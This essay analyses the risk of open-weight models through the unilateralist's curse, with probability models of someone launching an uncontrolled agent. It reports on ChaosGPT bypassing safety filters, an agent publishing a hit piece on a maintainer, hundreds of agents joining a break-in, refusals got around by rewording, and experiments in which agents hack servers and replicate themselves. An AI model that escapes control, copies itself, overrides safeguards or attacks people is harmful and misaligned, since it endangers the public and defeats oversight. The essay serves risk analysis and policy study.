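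One month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent. Its instructions were to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it did no more than compile research on nuclear weapons and send tweets meant to influence people. It couldn't make workable long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread.

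Hendrycks and colleagues don't identify who launched ChaosGPT or give a motive. Its instructions are extremely malicious, but they also read like a prank or a stunt, and someone who really wanted to destroy humanity would have had little reason to pursue that goal on Twitter. The launcher also depended on a closed model that OpenAI could have cut off. ChaosGPT shows that at least one person was willing to give an agent such goals within weeks of a new model's release, but it is poor evidence that this person wanted the agent to achieve them.

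Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called demonstrations of this kind "impotent", but maintained that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. Bengio wrote in 2023 that language models had little or no agency, though Auto-GPT, a program that sets a model to work on a goal, had shown that they could acquire it. Agents have improved since then, and the break-in at Hugging Face, though accidental, showed that they now have at least one of the abilities ChaosGPT lacked.

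The MJ Rathbun case is better documented. In February 2026 the agent, using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The change addressed a minor performance problem that the project had labeled as a good task for newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), who thought the account was running on OpenClaw. The post complained of "gatekeeping" and said Shambaugh had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

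At first nobody claimed the agent, which was still active on GitHub when Shambaugh wrote about the aftermath in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator then came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki, the operator described an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts, running on a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the operator's system). The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They kept it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh and didn't explain why.

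The operator set up the sandbox with their own safety in mind. It kept their personal data from leaking but did nothing to protect strangers whom the agent might write about. Spreading the work over several providers also weakened oversight of the agent, because a company that sees only part of what an agent does is less likely to notice a problem and cut off access. The operator could have shut down the virtual machine at any time, so this was not a launch in the strict sense. But they left it running for six days, so the ability to shut it down did little to protect the people affected.

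The harm was small but awkward to undo. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never said. He concluded that another AI had made them up and pointed out that they were now part of the public record. Ars Technica withdrew the article.

There is some doubt about how much of this an AI did by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and says that people are overhyping and misrepresenting such agents. It found a great deal of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that plainly came from humans pretending to be AI. Somebody who wants attention has a reason to exaggerate an agent's independence, and so does somebody whose agent has insulted a stranger. The only evidence of the operator's motive is also the operator's own account,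 which was given anonymously.

A person can leave an agent unsupervised without meaning to release it. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run for days unmonitored. Companies that do this still mean to stay in control, but an outsider would have trouble telling a careless owner from one who released an agent on purpose.

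### Did others hold back?

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example that is close to the original curse. A research team wants to publish an AI system with biological skills because it could save lives, while other teams think the risk of bioweapons is too great. The least risk-averse team decides for all of them. Confirming a real case like this would require finding people who could have released a system but declined because of the harm it might do, followed by someone who released it.

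The publication of the hydrogen bomb's secret is a fairly close example of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues report that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the harm of helping other countries build the weapon. The governments did hold back while the magazine went ahead, but they had selfish reasons for secrecy as well as good ones, so their restraint is weak evidence that they judged publication bad for the world.

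Neither of the AI cases meets the test. GPT-4 was only a month old when ChaosGPT appeared, and the person who launched it may have been the first to think of the idea and carry it out. Many others could have done the same, but there is no evidence that they considered it and declined. OpenAI had held back in a sense, by building the filters that the project bypassed.

The matplotlib project at least had a rule reserving the task for humans, so anyone who kept their agent away from it was holding back. But MJ Rathbun's operator may not have known about the rule, and agents were already sending code to many projects without anyone's approval. The case was unusual because of the blog post, and there is no sign that other owners had considered having their agents attack a maintainer and decided against it.

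People who decide against launching an agent seldom announce it, so cases like these can't show whether the person who launched one was the most reckless of those who considered it or just the first to think of it. Having the idea first should matter less over time, however. Bostrom notes that people are more likely to choose a destructive act once an earlier one has made it a familiar option. After ChaosGPT, anyone who follows AI news knows that they could give an agent destructive goals, and OpenClaw has made it easy to leave an agent running unattended. Whether owners do so now depends less on having the idea and more on what they want and how much the harm bothers them.

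Both cases also involved little harm, and when V* is only slightly below zero, ordinary curiosity is a large enough personal term to get someone to act. It would take a much larger error or a much stronger motive for someone to launch an agent they expected to kill people, and the people who have launched agents so far may have neither.

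## How open weights turn a few deciders into many

Someone who wants to launch a dangerous agent first needs a model good enough to run it, and only a few companies can train one. While such a model stays on its developer's machines, everyone else uses it on the developer's terms. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable computers can launch an agent built on the model without permission. A few developers therefore decide whether to release, and if any of them does, each person in a much larger group can decide whether to launch.

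### The odds before and after a release

If 10,000 people have a model's weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching an uncontrolled agent within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 63%, even though almost all of them are harmless. If the developer had instead kept the weights and given access to 20 vetted users, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance, that chance would be 0.2%. Vetting should lower it further, because the developer can turn away people who have no good reason to want access.

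The table shows how the chance of at least one launch depends on the number of people, the time that passes and the risk each person poses.

| People able to launch | 1 in 10,000 per year, after one year | 1 in 10,000 per year, after three years | 1 in a million per year, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
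| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

A developer who sees no launch in the first year cannot assume there will not be one later, because the weights stay public and the same people can decide again the next year.

Nobody knows the risk per person. Bostrom's figure of one in a million covers only people bent on destruction, and curious or reckless people would add to it. If the users are a random sample, the odds that someone launches are the same whether each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so or one person in 10,000 is certain to and the rest never would. The difference does matter for vetting, which works only if the dangerous people can be told apart from the others. As with developers, the odds are lower if users tend to make the same errors.

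The developers' decision and the launchers' decision fit into one formula. Let Q be the chance that at least one developer releases, M the number of people who could launch after a release, m the number who could launch without one, and p each person's chance of launching. The chance of a launch is then

P = Q[1 − (1 − p)^M] + (1 − Q)[1 − (1 − p)^m]

Suppose six developers could each release a model, and the true value of the release is V* = −2. The formula for the curse puts the probability Q that at least one of them does so at 12.9%. If there are 10,000 possible launchers after a release and 20 without one, and each launches with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one launch is 8.3%. About 98% of that comes from the cases in which a developer releases the model.

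A developer therefore has to weigh the harm the model's least careful user will do against the benefits to all users. The decision depends heavily on how much damage one launched agent could do. If each of 10,000 users gains 1 unit from the model and a launch would do 20,000 units of harm, the expected harm is about 12,600 against benefits of 10,000, so the developer should not release it. If a launch would do only 5,000 units of harm, the expected harm is about 3,200 and the release is worthwhile.

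### Whether a release makes a launch unavoidable

These odds assume that people who have the weights can launch an agent. They can do so only if nobody can recall the copies, and if they can get around the safeguards and afford to run the agent. The launch matters only if nobody can stop the agent afterwards.

Few people dispute that copies of published weights are impossible to recall. Even the companies that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, accept that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Licenses do little to help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the license barred military use.

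The evidence on safeguards is more mixed, but most of it is discouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that malicious users can remove a model's refusals and filters and also train the model in harmful abilities that the developer left out. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

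Some models fail to block harmful requests even without alteration. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or to help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

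Developers can try to make safeguards last through tamper-resistant training, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. In 2024 researchers reported that models trained this way kept their safeguards through long runs of fine-tuning. Later that year a Princeton-led team retested such methods and found that small changes to the attack often defeated them. The method protects best against attacks its designers thought of, and people who download the weights can try others for as long as they like.

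Filtering the training data looks more durable, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI removed texts relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The filtered models largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, and the researchers saw no loss of other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool. This gap is serious for agents, because one with a browser can look up much of what its model never learned. Filtering also suits dangerous knowledge better than general skills. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens, but not material that teaches planning and programming, because customers want agents with those skills.

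OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible at biological tasks, as a skilled adversary might. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang. Two other open models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On other tasks, such as finding the errors in a laboratory protocol, the models fell far short of experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible.

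This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the published model refuses, since the unaltered model refused some of the questions. But its result is a reliable worst case only if OpenAI's fine-tuning was at least as good as any that outsiders manage later.

Launchers seldom have to bypass a model's safeguards to make it autonomous, because developers already train open models to work as agents, which customers pay for. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it had state-of-the-art results in agentic web search and browsing, as Zhang notes. The launcher also chooses the software around the model, which often determines whether the agent pauses for a person's approval.

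Cost is a weaker barrier to launching an agent than to developing one. Open models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Few individuals own the servers that the largest open models need, but cloud companies rent out access to those models, and smaller ones run on a single good machine. Prices are also falling. The Chinese developer MiniMax claims that an update cut the cost of its model by 70%, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A hobbyist can afford to run one copy of an agent, but thousands working together would need a company's budget.

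Once an agent is running on downloaded weights, no model provider can cut it off, whereas OpenAI could have cut off ChaosGPT. If the launcher rents computers from a host, the host can close the account, but the launcher can take the same weights to another host.

### Abilities that appear after the release

The number of possible launchers can grow after the release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers published s1, a set of only 1,000 worked examples that could teach a model to reason at length before answering. Anyone with Llama's weights could then cheaply give it an ability that nobody could have tested for when Meta decided to publish. The software around a model can also give it new abilities, as Auto-GPT showed.

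If a release enables 1,000 people to launch a dangerous agent in its first year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one launch is 9.5%, according to the table. If better fine-tuning methods and cheaper computing raise the number of people to 10,000 in the second year, the chance for that year is 63%. The risk rises without any new decision by the developer, who has no way to respond.

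Tests before a release can reveal a danger more reliably than they can rule one out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests of an AI system "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. The model is closed, so Anthropic can add filters or withdraw it if new evidence turns up. A developer with the same doubts about an open model has to settle them before publishing it.

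When someone discovers a new ability in an old model, defenders may already have better models. That is reasonable reassurance in contests such as hacking, where the outcome depends on which side has the stronger tools. It is less reassuring when an ability is dangerous above some fixed level. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its instructions remain just as useful after better models exist.

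### How many developers can release, and how far behind they are

At least six developers have published weights for models fairly close to the best closed ones: Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Xiaomi (MiMo), Mistral and Amazon (Ergo). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 4 are among the newest, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Alibaba, Meta, MiniMax, Nvidia, Reflection, Google and OpenAI have also published weights, though several of them keep their best models closed. At V* = −2, the chance that at least one developer releases is 12.9% with six independent developers and 24% with twelve. Developers also decide again with each new model, so even a small group has many opportunities to make a mistake.

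Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. On tests of hacking skill, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

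*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, dated December 3, 2026. It counts the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177.

These numbers probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* measures the gap on 17 benchmarks as the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, which conflicts with AISI's finding that it narrowed on cyber tasks. The private figures may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose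 versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

Results for individual models show a similar gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research but scored 47 on a broad index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent closed models on cyber tasks.

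For launches, the longer estimates are probably the better guide, because an unsupervised agent has to work reliably over many steps and short benchmark questions test this poorly. The nonprofit METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A commenter on the 17-benchmark analysis points out that METR put Kimi K2, from November 2025, at about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than eight months earlier.

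Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could also grow to nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and closed developers are making distillation harder. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people believe Chinese developers owe much of their progress to it, though several of those developers deny this. If the belief is right, closed developers have been helping open ones by selling access to their models.

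Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to prepare for a new danger. If lags of three to ten months continue, a model about as capable as those behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face will become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and May 2027.

### One release and the restraint of everyone else

Suppose six developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model. The chance that at least one does is 47%. If five of them promise never to release, the chance falls to 10%, so their restraint matters a good deal while the sixth is undecided. But if the sixth does release, their restraint no longer limits access, because thousands of people can then launch an agent with that one model.

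Developers do not have to apply the same standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company is free to publish a model with little testing even if another considers it too dangerous to release openly. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, but that decision did not bind Moonshot or Z.ai.

One release can also make the next easier to justify. Part of OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss was that another open model already performed at or near its level. This argument about marginal risk is sound for a single decision, but if every developer uses it, each release becomes the baseline for the next. Together, several releases can then add a lot of risk, even if each developer's own assessment shows only a small increase.

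However, one release does not always cancel everyone else's restraint, because models differ in capability. If the leading companies keep their weights private and a company six months behind publishes, the public gets the weaker model. The leaders' restraint then delays public access to stronger models, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with the time. The delay would not help if the weaker model were already good enough to do the harm.

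### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organizations published an open letter on American AI leadership. By August 3 more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the agent project OpenClaw, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its head, Dario Amodei, explained why on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*.

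Amodei and the signatories disagree about safety, but they agree on more than their argument in the press suggested. Amodei says that Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

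The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because outsiders can't see how they fail, intruders can steal them, and if the world depends on only a few, a failure in any one can do widespread damage. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and build safeguards.

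Hugging Face's recent experience supports the case for open weights. When it investigated the July break-in, it first turned to a commercial provider's model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. However, the safeguards got in the way because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a provider could remove that obstacle by giving trusted defenders wider access, without publishing the model's weights.

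Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defense would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. In cybersecurity, too, Zhang points out that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the edge in the short term.

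The signatories draw their main example from cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, and Amodei draws his from biology, where they can't. Both could be right about their own example, but one set of weights can contain abilities in both fields. A developer can't release the cybersecurity abilities alone unless filtering or some other method removes the biological ones. Amodei describes one possible method, research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, as promising but unproven.

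Commercial interests may have influenced both positions. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of trying to protect its business. Commercial interest explains OpenAI's position less well, since it sells access to closed models but signed the letter.

Amodei objects to the proposed ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. The ban would apply at launch, after the weights have been released, and would restrict law-abiding businesses, which are unlikely to launch a dangerous agent, but not careless or malicious users. He wants governments to act before release by requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting weaker models made by startups and universities. The signatories also favor testing, but want protections "tied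 to real and demonstrated harms". If a harm first appears in the world rather than in a test, protection comes too late for that model because its weights are already out.

Mandatory tests would still miss abilities that people draw out later, and they work only where somebody enforces them. Amodei says that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Of the six developers closest to the frontier, four are Chinese, one is French and one, Amazon, is American, so a rule that bound only American developers would leave five free to publish.

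## Whether one launched agent is enough to decide the outcome

One launched agent may not be enough to cause a disaster. The person who launched ChaosGPT acted alone and without anyone's consent, but the agent did almost nothing. The unilateralist's curse is serious when one person's act determines the outcome for everyone else, as Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia did. A single careless owner has little effect on the outcome if real harm takes a hundred launches, or if defenders can deal with each agent as it appears.

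### One act, the sum of acts, or a threshold

Economists ask a similar question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest.

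Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defenses in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The strength of the wall may depend on the builders' combined work. If the enemy attacks the wall at its lowest point, the laziest builder determines how safe the city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder can protect everyone. The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar distinction in *Why Cooperate?*. One country can build a satellite navigation system that the whole world uses, but some goods need every country to take part.

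Harms can follow the same rules. Carbon emissions add up, so one small country's emissions make little difference. The rabbits followed the best-shot rule, because the landowner who did most to import them determined the result for all the others. Other harms have a threshold. A fish stock, for example, can withstand moderate fishing but collapses if the total catch gets too large.

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes the "free-driver" problem, in which one country could impose a harm on the rest. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to be a free rider and leave the work to others. But cooling the planet with reflective particles is so cheap, at perhaps $8 billion a year, that a country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone.

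But he adds that the country could do this only "if unopposed". The cooling would also wear off. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles lowered the average temperature by about half a degree, and the effect was gone within a year or two. A free driver therefore has to keep spraying, which gives other countries time to make it stop.

A launched agent also takes little to start and has to keep running, but whether one is enough to decide the outcome depends on what it does. Each additional agent that sends spam or commits petty fraud makes matters slightly worse. An agent that helps its launcher make a contagious virus could do catastrophic harm in a single act, because the virus spreads by itself. Disrupting the internet or a power grid on a large scale would probably take many agents and a lot of computing power, but if an agent can copy itself, one launch might be enough.

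### The chance that a launch succeeds

The earlier formula for launches needs one more term. Let s be the chance that a launched agent persists and does serious harm. With M possible launchers who each launch with probability p, as before, the chance that at least one launch succeeds in this sense is

P = 1 − (1 − ps)^M

In the earlier example with 10,000 possible launchers, the chance of at least one launch in a year was 63%. If only one launched agent in 100 persists and does serious harm, the chance of serious harm is about 1%. The table shows how the chance of serious harm rises with the number of launches and with s.

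| Average number of launches | s = 1 in 100 | s = 1 in 10 | s = 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An average of ten launches could come from 100,000 people over one year or 10,000 people over ten years. But agents' abilities will probably change over ten years. Suppose there is one launch a year on average and s starts at 1 in 100. The chance of serious harm within five years is about 5% if s stays constant and 27% if it doubles every year.

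The table assumes that each launch succeeds or fails independently. If many launchers use the same model against the same defenses, their agents may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where either all of them succeed or none do, a hundred launches are no more dangerous than one, and the bottom left figure falls from 63% to about 1%. The true figure is probably between these two, because launchers will supply different amounts of money and choose different targets.

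The chance that a launched agent succeeds can also rise quickly because success takes several steps. The agent has to obtain money or computers, copy itself, avoid shutdown and then do the harm. If it has a one in three chance at each step, it completes all four about 1.2% of the time. Doubling the chance at each step to two in three raises this to about 20%, a sixteenfold increase. A run of failed launches is therefore weak evidence that agents will keep failing, especially if each new model is a little better at every step.

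A deliberate launcher also makes some of the steps easier. An AI system that escaped from a company would have to get its own weights out, whereas a launcher who has already downloaded the weights can give the agent its first computer, a cloud account and some cash. If the agent crashes, the launcher may be able to start another.

### Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

In 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Researchers have since measured some of the abilities such agents would need.

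The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built 20 tests called RepliBench. In some of them, a model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, or buy computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them.

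These figures don't estimate s, because the institute ran the tests in a closed environment, often with simulated versions of banks and cloud providers, and tested each ability separately. According to UK AISI, a model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all would not prove that it could. The 2025 report judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about accidents but not about deliberate launches, because a launcher can tell an agent to copy itself.

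Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in 2026. With a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a web server that the researchers had built with a known type of flaw, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The open models copied their own weights, while the closed models, which could not do this, copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

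| Model | Weights | Runs | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | closed | 85 | 0% |
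| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 36 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what a launcher could do, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but rewording the task often got around the refusals. The samples are small, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. The researchers also didn't fine-tune any model for the task, which a determined launcher might do.

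Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two, so breaking in was not the hardest part. Most of the progress between May 2025 and February 2026 was in moving the weights and getting the copy to work. These are ordinary engineering skills that developers want their models to have.

The copies could also replicate themselves. In one trial, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada, and it spread without human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the researchers stopped it. This was a single demonstration. In the larger set of controlled runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second machine and 6% at the third.

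The conditions favored the agent. Each server had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where the agent could find them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find poorly protected servers with graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run AI models, and few servers on the internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

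Few tests measure persistence while someone is trying to stop the agent. A scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer by having an automated process repeatedly scale down the services that agents have deployed. A real defender would be harder to outlast than a fixed process, because people can change tactics when an agent comes back. None of these tests measure what a copy could do once running, so they help estimate the early steps of the success term but not the harm.

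Developers now have less reason to run such tests. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### When copies outnumber shutdowns

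Whether one launch is enough depends on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If the average is below one, the agent's descendants eventually die out, however many there are at first, but if it is above one, they may keep multiplying. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number and use it to tell whether an outbreak will spread.

Suppose each attempt to copy succeeds one time in three, roughly as for Qwen3.6-27B. If each copy makes three attempts before someone shuts it down, it produces one new copy on average, and the line of copies is certain to die out eventually. With four attempts, the average is 1.33, and the chance that the line never dies out is about 57%, as long as conditions stay the same. If an open model succeeded 81% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, two attempts per copy would raise that chance to about 94%.

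Success would be much rarer against ordinary servers, but an agent might get many attempts. Air and colleagues found that copying took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is enough time for 240 hour-long attempts. If only one in 100 succeeded, each copy would make 2.4 new ones on average. This calculation assumes that the agent can find 240 suitable servers and that defenders don't notice the very large file transfers, so it probably overstates the danger today.

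If the agents' reproduction number is below one, each launch adds some temporary harm. If it is above one, a single launch can decide the outcome because the agents can keep multiplying. A modest improvement in agents could therefore greatly increase one launcher's influence over the outcome, and a modest improvement in how quickly companies detect intrusions could greatly reduce it.

Large numbers of agents can also do things that a few can't. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents put their own tasks at risk to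 gather information for the others. This suggests that 700 agents can do more than 700 times the harm of one, as would happen if some harms require a threshold number of agents.

Nobody launched those agents to attack anyone, and they ran on OpenAI's computers. Activity fell sharply, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended and partly because the attack wasn't yielding what they were trying to get. Someone acting alone would have to pay for that many agents, or the agents would have to find their own computers.

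### The case that defenders can keep up

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open models pose a limited danger of AI takeover. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models are safe and the open ones are dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and will still be stronger afterward. This lowers s in the formula, because a launched agent would face defenders who already have better tools.

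His second argument is about computing power. In 2016 he worried about open AI because he assumed that progress would come from algorithms, so anyone with a leaked copy could build the next version. Progress turned out to take huge amounts of computing power. A launcher can run an open model but can't improve it much, so the agent will probably fall further behind the leading companies' models.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues give related reasons to think of chips as a limit. They expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They compare chips to uranium and want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists. If they are right about power, someone who launches an agent on one rented machine is weak next to a company with a million chips. They don't draw that conclusion, however, because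 they think one launch could be enough to decide the outcome.

Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for the GPU that their smaller models need, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A persistent agent would have to earn that for every copy, or steal the computing power. But running 700 copies for five days would cost only $84,000 to $168,000, even if each had its own GPU. Computing costs are a serious obstacle to a large population of agents that lasts for years, but a much smaller one to a short attack.

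Varian's model of attackers and defenders supports Alexander's optimism under some conditions. Each side compares the cost of effort with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower cost relative to what it stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower relative cost, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. Agents lower the cost of attacking, but better AI models also lower the cost of defending, so the outcome depends on which cost falls more.

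Alexander also expects warnings. He thinks people dislike preparing for disasters but respond strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has started. In his view, AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and an attack that kills two people would lead governments to act. He expects the same with hacking. If he is right, a person who launches a harmful agent early on would help bring about the restrictions that stop later agents.

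He concedes that attacks may be too rare to provide the warning. Suppose people attempt one attack every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody attempts an attack during that year is 61%. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent, which would lower that chance. With four attempts a year, it would be 2%. His argument is therefore stronger for hacking, which happens every day, than for biological attacks.

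### Why a lead may not be enough

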